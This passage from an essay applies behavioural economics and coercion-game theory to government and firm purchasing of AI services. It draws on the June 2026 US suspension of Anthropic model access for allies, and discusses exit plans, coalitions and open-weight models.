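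Buyers who narrowly escape a loss may be reassured by it when they should take it as a warning. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near-miss in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who knew of a near-miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure.

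In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

The eighteen-day suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a near-miss for most customers, because few firms had yet built anything on it. A firm would learn more by estimating what eighteen days without its present AI system would cost, now that its staff rely on it, than by concluding that such disputes are short and harmless. Rehearsing the move to a second supplier may also help, because it gives staff some experience of an event they would otherwise only read about.

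### When someone else will pay

An official can judge the odds correctly and still neglect a loss that will fall on a successor. Suppose an official signs a contract and changes jobs after two years, while the agency stays with the supplier for six, as France's health platform did with Microsoft. If the chance of a political event is 0.5 per cent a month, it is about 30 per cent over the six years but only 11 per cent during the official's two. The official gets the credit for a quick start, while nearly two-thirds of the risk falls on successors.

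Mortgages offer a rough parallel. The US Office of Financial Research's *Understanding the role of home equity in flood insurance demand* (2024) reports that homeowners with little equity are less inclined to buy flood insurance. They have less to lose because the lender would bear much of the loss.

Better information about the odds would not change such an official's mind. The agency would have to give responsibility for the exit plan to someone who is staying. Fear of blame can also push officials the other way, towards blocking a good supplier.

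### Political threats are vivid

The evidence so far suggests that buyers will give political risk too little weight. But ministers seldom use the systems they argue about, so they learn of the risk mostly from briefings and newspapers. The experiments predict that they will give it too much weight.

Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, gives an idea of its size. In the 1992 version, a loss with probability *p* gets the weight

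*p*^0.69 ÷ [*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

A 2 per cent chance therefore counts as about 6 per cent. In the example above, a minister who weighted the risk this way would put the expected loss at nearly £19m a year instead of £6m, and so would turn down a supplier worth £12m a year.

Hotel stays in Israel show both reactions to the same political threat. Palestinian attacks inside Israel began in the autumn of 2000 and killed people every month for three years. According to Yechiam and colleagues, foreign tourists' hotel nights were 80 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, while Israelis' were 20 per cent higher. Foreigners knew of the attacks from the news, but Israelis went out and nearly always came home unharmed. The researchers accept that other things contributed to the difference, including lower prices and how easily tourists can go elsewhere.

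France was similarly split over Palantir. Politicians called for independence from American technology, while the intelligence service that used the software every day kept it. As with the Israelis, though, the service may have kept it because giving it up would have hurt the service much more than it would have hurt the critics.

Officials may also be too ready to believe in threats. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, analyses more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO members and partner countries. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 57 per cent of the time. Friedman connects this readiness to believe false statements with threat inflation, in which governments treat ambiguous signs of danger as certain.

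The same data also show the opposite error. Statements that officials gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Officials may therefore be too sure that a supplier is dangerous or too sure that it isn't. They were answering quick survey questions, mostly about current facts, so the figures show their first instincts, not how they would judge a supplier after months of work.

In *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, Hadar and Fox (2009) attribute much of the gap between these two kinds of decision to people not knowing which events are possible. Since June 2026, every buyer of American AI has had reason to know that Washington can order a model withdrawn. This should make buyers less likely to ignore the risk of being cut off, but it does little to make them consider secret access to data.

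Agencies probably give rare losses too little weight more often than too much when they renew a contract or decide whether to pay for an exit plan, because the people involved have used the system without trouble. Too much weight is more likely when ministers choose a supplier soon after a scandal. These are inferences from other settings. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski and colleagues, 2023) points out that most experiments use a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and get numbers as feedback. A ministry chooses a main AI supplier every few years and may never learn whether it chose well.

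### What would settle it

Before signing, buyers could record how likely they think each kind of political event is, and researchers could later compare these estimates with what happened. If buyers say 6 per cent a year and the true rate is 2 per cent, 500 buyer-years should produce about 10 events instead of the 30 their estimates imply, which is a clear difference. With 100 buyer-years, the expected counts are two and six, and chance could easily hide the error.

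Spending gives quicker evidence. A ministry that gives up £12m a year to avoid a £300m loss is treating the annual chance of that loss as at least 4 per cent, unless it is paying extra to avoid a loss it could not survive. A ministry that refuses to spend £1m a year on an exit plan that would save £200m if it were needed is treating the annual chance of needing it as below 0.5 per cent. If the same ministry makes both decisions about similar suppliers, at least one is wrong. A missing exit plan is weaker evidence by itself, because Kim found that people neglect even announced shutdowns.

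Researchers could also study the June 2026 suspension the way Gallagher studied floods. They could compare firms that lost Fable 5 with similar firms that only read about it, and count how many in each group pay for a second supplier over the next few years. Gallagher found that unflooded communities in the same local television market as flooded ones bought about a third as much extra insurance, whether or not the two had similar flood histories. An early rise in spending on second suppliers would not prove that firms had overreacted, because the order was the first of its kind and firms learned something new from it. If the spending then faded while the government kept the same powers, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

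A ministry can test in an afternoon whether the wording of a question sways its staff's risk estimates. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes how Friedman asked half of a group of officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. A ministry could ask half its staff for the chance that political trouble will interrupt the supplier's service in the next three years, and the other half for the chance that it won't. The two averages should add up to about 100 per cent. If they add up to 130, staff are agreeing with whatever the question suggests, and the ministry should not use either figure in its calculations.

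## How buyers, suppliers and governments respond to one another

A ministry that estimates the chance of political trouble is partly guessing how other people will behave, and they can adjust to what the ministry does. A government gains little by threatening a customer that could leave next month, so the chance of trouble depends partly on how ready the customer is to switch suppliers. It also depends on other customers, because a trusted alternative needs enough of them to pay for its development.

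### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a powerful state can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. This gives it influence over them even without an interruption, because they know what they could lose. Other economists ignored the book for decades, according to *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, but interest in the subject has since revived. Harvard University's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a test of Hirschman's predictions by the economists Yang and Ernest Liu, who found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

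Hirschman was mostly thinking of trade between pairs of countries. In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman studied networks, such as those that carry bank messages and internet traffic. Businesses build these networks to save money, and most of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. For a buyer of AI, this means a government could compel the supplier to give it access to the buyer's data, or cut off the buyer's service.

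To monitor or exclude others through a hub, a state needs physical control of it and laws that let the state give orders to whoever runs it. Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could monitor banks and cut them off through the financial messaging system SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could monitor others without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for shutting other states out. AI services seemed to be in the same position as the internet until June 2026, when the commerce secretary applied export law to Anthropic's models.

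Farrell and Newman do not expect these effects in markets that have many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. AI only partly fits that description. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, and they run them in their own or their partners' data centres, which gives a government a convenient place to intervene. But users can run a downloaded open-weight model without going through a hub.

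### What a dominant state can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a model. Its main example is financial services, but the reasoning also covers other products that get better or cheaper as more people use them. Events happen in this order:

1. Each government decides how far its firms may rely on the dominant state's system and how much to subsidise a system at home.
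2. The dominant state makes demands on foreign users, such as payments, trade restrictions or political concessions, and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses.
3. Each user accepts or refuses, and then does business with whatever systems it still has.

A user accepts if

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀,

where *V* is what it earns with access to the dominant system, *T* is the cost of meeting the demands, and *V*₀ is what it earns without access. The most the dominant state can demand is therefore *V* − *V*₀.

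Suppose a country gets £10bn a year of value from the dominant state's AI. A home system would be worth £4bn if everyone in the country used it, but only £3bn as a neglected backup. If the country adopts the foreign AI, the dominant state can demand concessions that cost the country up to £7bn. That would leave it with £3bn, which is £1bn less than if everyone had used the home system from the start. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, every government anticipates this and keeps the foreign system out entirely. They call this result extreme, but their fuller model has the same tendency.

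Governments that each make a sensible choice to leave a shared system do badly as a group, because every departure makes the system less useful to the remaining countries and gives the next one more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues show that all of them would have been better off if no one had been able to coerce anyone, even without cooperation between governments. This problem is probably smaller for AI than for payments, because one ministry's model works whether or not another ministry uses it. With AI, the waste would come mainly from countries paying separately for the same development work.

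The dominant state also loses, since it receives nothing from a country that stays away. If the dominant state could credibly promise to demand no more than £4bn, the country in the example would join and keep £6bn, and both would gain. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful states accept international rules partly for this reason.

A small amount of diversification can also go a long way. In a standard version of the formula that such models use, losing an input that takes a share *s* of spending multiplies the cost of the job by

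1 ÷ √(1 − *s*),

if users can substitute other inputs fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of three). A country that relies on the dominant state for 95 per cent of the input would face costs about 4.5 times as high after a cut-off. At 85 per cent they would be 2.6 times as high, and at 75 per cent twice as high. The first ten points of diversification therefore help much more than the next ten. The formula assumes that the smaller supplier can expand once the big one has gone. An agency with an open-weight model on its own machines can do that only if it has spare machines or can rent some.

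The model fits some threats better than others. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get American chips. European governments weakened their security law because they feared Chinese retaliation. This is close to what Hirschman described, since China did not have to cut anything off. But Turkey kept its Russian air defence system and lost the F-35. Either it valued the Russian system more, or it doubted that Washington would act, whereas users in the model never doubt the threat.

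Firms may also give in to pressure that their governments would resist. In a follow-up paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a private target weighs only its own losses. A company might hand over its customers' data to keep an AI service it needs, even though most of the harm would fall on the customers. A government therefore has some reason to limit what its firms can agree to, even if the firms are happy with their suppliers.

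If the theory is right, the simple model undervalues an exit plan. In the earlier example, the £10m plan left the buyer £9.5m better off than with the trusted alternative. If being ready to leave also halved the hazard rate, because threats against the buyer would be less effective, the expected loss would fall from £16.5m to about £8.6m and the buyer would be £17.4m better off. The hazard rate would fall only for deliberate pressure. The June 2026 order would have reached Anthropic's customers however well they had prepared.

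### A game with two buyers

So far each buyer has dealt with the dominant state alone. Now suppose two ministries in different countries could share an alternative, such as a model they train together on European machines. The table shows the value each would get, with the first ministry's figure first.

| | Second ministry uses the dominant supplier | Second ministry backs the alternative |
|---|---|---|
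| **First ministry uses the dominant supplier** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **First ministry backs the alternative** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |

If both ministries use the dominant supplier, either one would drop from 2 to 0 by switching alone. If both back the alternative, either one would drop from 3 to 2 by switching back alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that each ministry is doing the best it can given what the other does. The second is better for both, but they may never reach it.

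Let *p* be the first ministry's estimate of the chance that the other will back the alternative. Backing the alternative is then worth 3*p* on average to the first ministry, and staying with the dominant supplier is worth 2 whatever the other does. The first ministry should back the alternative only if 3*p* is at least 2, which means *p* is at least two-thirds. If it thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to back the alternative, it should stay with the dominant supplier, even though it would prefer that both leave.

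The problem gets worse with more buyers. If the alternative needs five ministries and each of the other four is 90 per cent likely to join, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. That is just under the two-thirds needed to justify joining, so a ministry should still refuse even though each of its partners is likely to join. Projects that can start with two or three members have a much better chance.

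A common fund could make joining safer by guaranteeing 1 to any ministry left backing the alternative alone. Joining would then be worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), and the ministry should join if *p* is at least one-half. If the fund guaranteed slightly more than 2, joining would be the best choice whatever the other ministry did, so both would join and the fund would never have to pay. The fund would risk having to pay, though, if it had misjudged the figures and the alternative turned out to be worth only 1 to each ministry.

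Talking also helps, as long as a ministry that stays with the dominant supplier doesn't care what the other one does, because it then has no reason to lie about its plans. But it might care if a rival system would make the dominant supplier cut its prices. Each ministry would then want the other to build the alternative while it stayed and got the lower price, so its promises to join would be less credible.

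### What a deadline changes

The ministries could solve the problem by choosing one after the other. If the first signs a contract it cannot cancel, the second gets 3 by joining and 2 by not joining, so it joins. The first ministry can predict this, so it can safely sign first. When both have to choose by the end of the same month, neither can wait for the other to sign, so each has to guess what the other will do.

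The alternative also usually takes time to build, while the dominant supplier is ready now. If waiting reduces the shared alternative's value to each ministry by 0.5, to 2.5, a ministry should join only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the other will too. If waiting reduces the value by more than 1, both would be better off with the dominant supplier even if they trusted each other completely.

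Deadlines also affect whether buyers expect each other to join a shared move to another supplier. A ministry that knows its partner is in a hurry will think the partner less likely to join, and the partner will think the same about the ministry. Farrell and Newman make a related point that a challenger to an established network needs a better product and must also persuade many users to move together. A dominant supplier can disrupt such an effort without sabotage by offering a discount that expires before the prospective partners next meet.

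Governments can weaken this effect by buying the dominant system for a year to meet their deadlines while also signing a promise to join the alternative if a specified number of others do. This condition prevents any government that signs from ending up as the only member.

### Racing to be first

Supporters of buying the most capable system now worry more about rivals than about partners. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied a similar rivalry in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asking when two competing firms would adopt a technology if either could go first. They showed that the threat of being overtaken leaves both firms equally well off, so going first brings no advantage.

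For example, two rival agencies could both adopt a system in a year's time, when it will be mature. An agency gains £2m for each month it has the system before its rival. But adopting early means paying more for a product with more faults, and going *n* months early costs £0.25m × *n*². An agency that was sure its rival would wait would go four months early, gaining £8m and paying £4m. Its rival could expect this and go five months early instead. The agencies keep trying to get ahead of each other until one adopts eight months early. The lead is then worth £16m and costs £16m, so that agency is no better off than the one that follows.

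This qualifies the American military memorandum's claim that "speed wins". The memorandum may still be right that coming second in a military race would be dangerous. But an official who counts the full £16m lead as profit, and ignores how the rival will respond, will accept too high a cost for speed. In the example, the extra cost comes partly from skipping checks, including checks on the supplier.

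Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt late together. Suppose each agency would gain £5m if both waited and shared the cost of testing, while the best possible head start is worth only £4m. Neither would then adopt early. Tax offices and health ministries in different countries are generally in this position, since one does not lose when another processes forms faster. Fudenberg and Tirole also showed that the equal-profit result does not extend beyond two competitors, so it may be a poor guide to a market in which dozens of firms are adopting AI.

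### Suppliers that invite competition

A supplier can lose sales if customers expect it to exploit them later. Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* that a company with a monopoly on a new product may then gain by letting in competitors after a delay. Their argument depends on setup costs, which customers incur before they can use the product.

Suppose a system is worth £10m to an agency, which has to spend £4m on setting it up. Once the agency has spent that money, the supplier can charge almost £10m. The agency expects this and does not buy, so the supplier earns nothing. If the supplier licenses its design to another company, competition might hold the price to £5m. The agency then pays £9m in all for something worth £10m, and the supplier gets a share of the £5m. Farrell and Gallini found that committing to competition in this way is profitable for the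 supplier when setup costs are large. When they are small, the supplier can typically earn as much without it.

Customers can also insist that a supplier license its technology to other companies, as IBM did when it chose an Intel chip for its first personal computer in 1981. Intel had to license the design to other manufacturers, including AMD, and IBM got a more reliable supply and lower prices. Intel was not yet powerful enough to refuse, and few ministries have that kind of bargaining power over a leading AI company today.

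Licensing protects a buyer against high prices better than against politics, because a supplier cannot bind its own government. The June 2026 order restricted who could use Anthropic's models, so a British company hosting a licensed copy would presumably have had to switch it off too. American penalties can also reach firms with no presence in the United States, as Farrell and Newman note of the sanctions on Iran reimposed in 2018.

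A supplier that publishes its model's parameters makes a stronger promise, because it cannot take them back. This may help explain why American firms that would never send their data to China run Chinese models on their own servers. The models' makers had other reasons to publish, such as attracting developers, so their success is only suggestive evidence for Farrell and Gallini's theory. The promise also covers only the published version. A maker that has won customers with open models can keep its next one closed, leaving those customers with an ageing system.

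### Galileo

European governments paid for the Galileo satellites to raise *V*₀ in the coercion model, which is what they would have left if the United States denied them the GPS signal. Galileo gives them some protection from coercion even if Washington never cuts off the signal.

Galileo also avoided most of the obstacles in the two-buyer game. European governments already had shared institutions and a shared budget, so they could decide together and none had to back the project alone. They also had no pressing deadline, because GPS kept working while they built the alternative.

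The result fits the pessimistic part of Clayton and colleagues' theory less well. Galileo did not divide users between two systems, because an ordinary phone can use both at once. The theory predicts costly fragmentation when a country has to give up the shared system to support its own, and no country had to make that choice in navigation.

Agencies can do something similar with AI if they write their software to send work to either of two models. But Galileo's price is a misleading guide to the price of a government's own AI model, which would need constant rebuilding. The government would probably also train the model on American chips, so it would still depend on the United States, the country the model was meant to protect it against.

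### The allies since June 2026

The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that the June order hit Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, although they share intelligence with Washington. On 16 June, *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report that the administration would make no exception for them. The order shocked several governments at once, which should have made it easier for them to act together.

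American allies' first moves were mostly national. Within three days of the US order blocking foreign access to some Anthropic models, Yicai's *美国封锁Anthropic部分模型境外访问，盟友加快AI主权布局* (2026), a Chinese business report, described them speeding up plans for their own AI. France announced a French replacement for Palantir. The News International noted that the French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. Clayton and colleagues predict this for governments that act separately, although intelligence agencies have good reasons to prefer domestic suppliers anyway.

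Joint action has been smaller. Before the order, the European Commission awarded contracts to four European-led cloud groups, worth at most €30m a year in total, or roughly one per cent of the price of a large cluster of AI chips. In August, two months after the shock that might have prompted joint action, Woodward and Rogoyski were still recommending that small and middle powers pool their AI capability by region.

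The suspension's short length probably made cooperation less likely. Governments need years to build a shared alternative, but Fable 5 was back after eighteen days. Each government could then benefit from the dominant supplier again at no extra cost, and had less reason to expect the others to keep funding an alternative. If the ban had lasted six months, staying with the American models would have been worth much less, and the allies would have needed less confidence in one another to cooperate.

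The coercion model does not explain the order very well. Washington demanded nothing from its allies, so they could not have regained the models by conceding something. If Christakis's account is right, they lost access because export law was the quickest tool available. Later events fit the model better. The commerce secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls, whereas Clayton and colleagues think a dominant state would do best to promise the opposite. The same administration wants to sell American AI to its allies, and every reminder that it can withdraw the product gives them a reason to buy less.

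The model implies that Washington would gain from granting the access guarantees that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, if the allies believed them. It also suggests that the allies should start work on an alternative before they negotiate, because if they have none, the United States can keep them as customers without promising anything.
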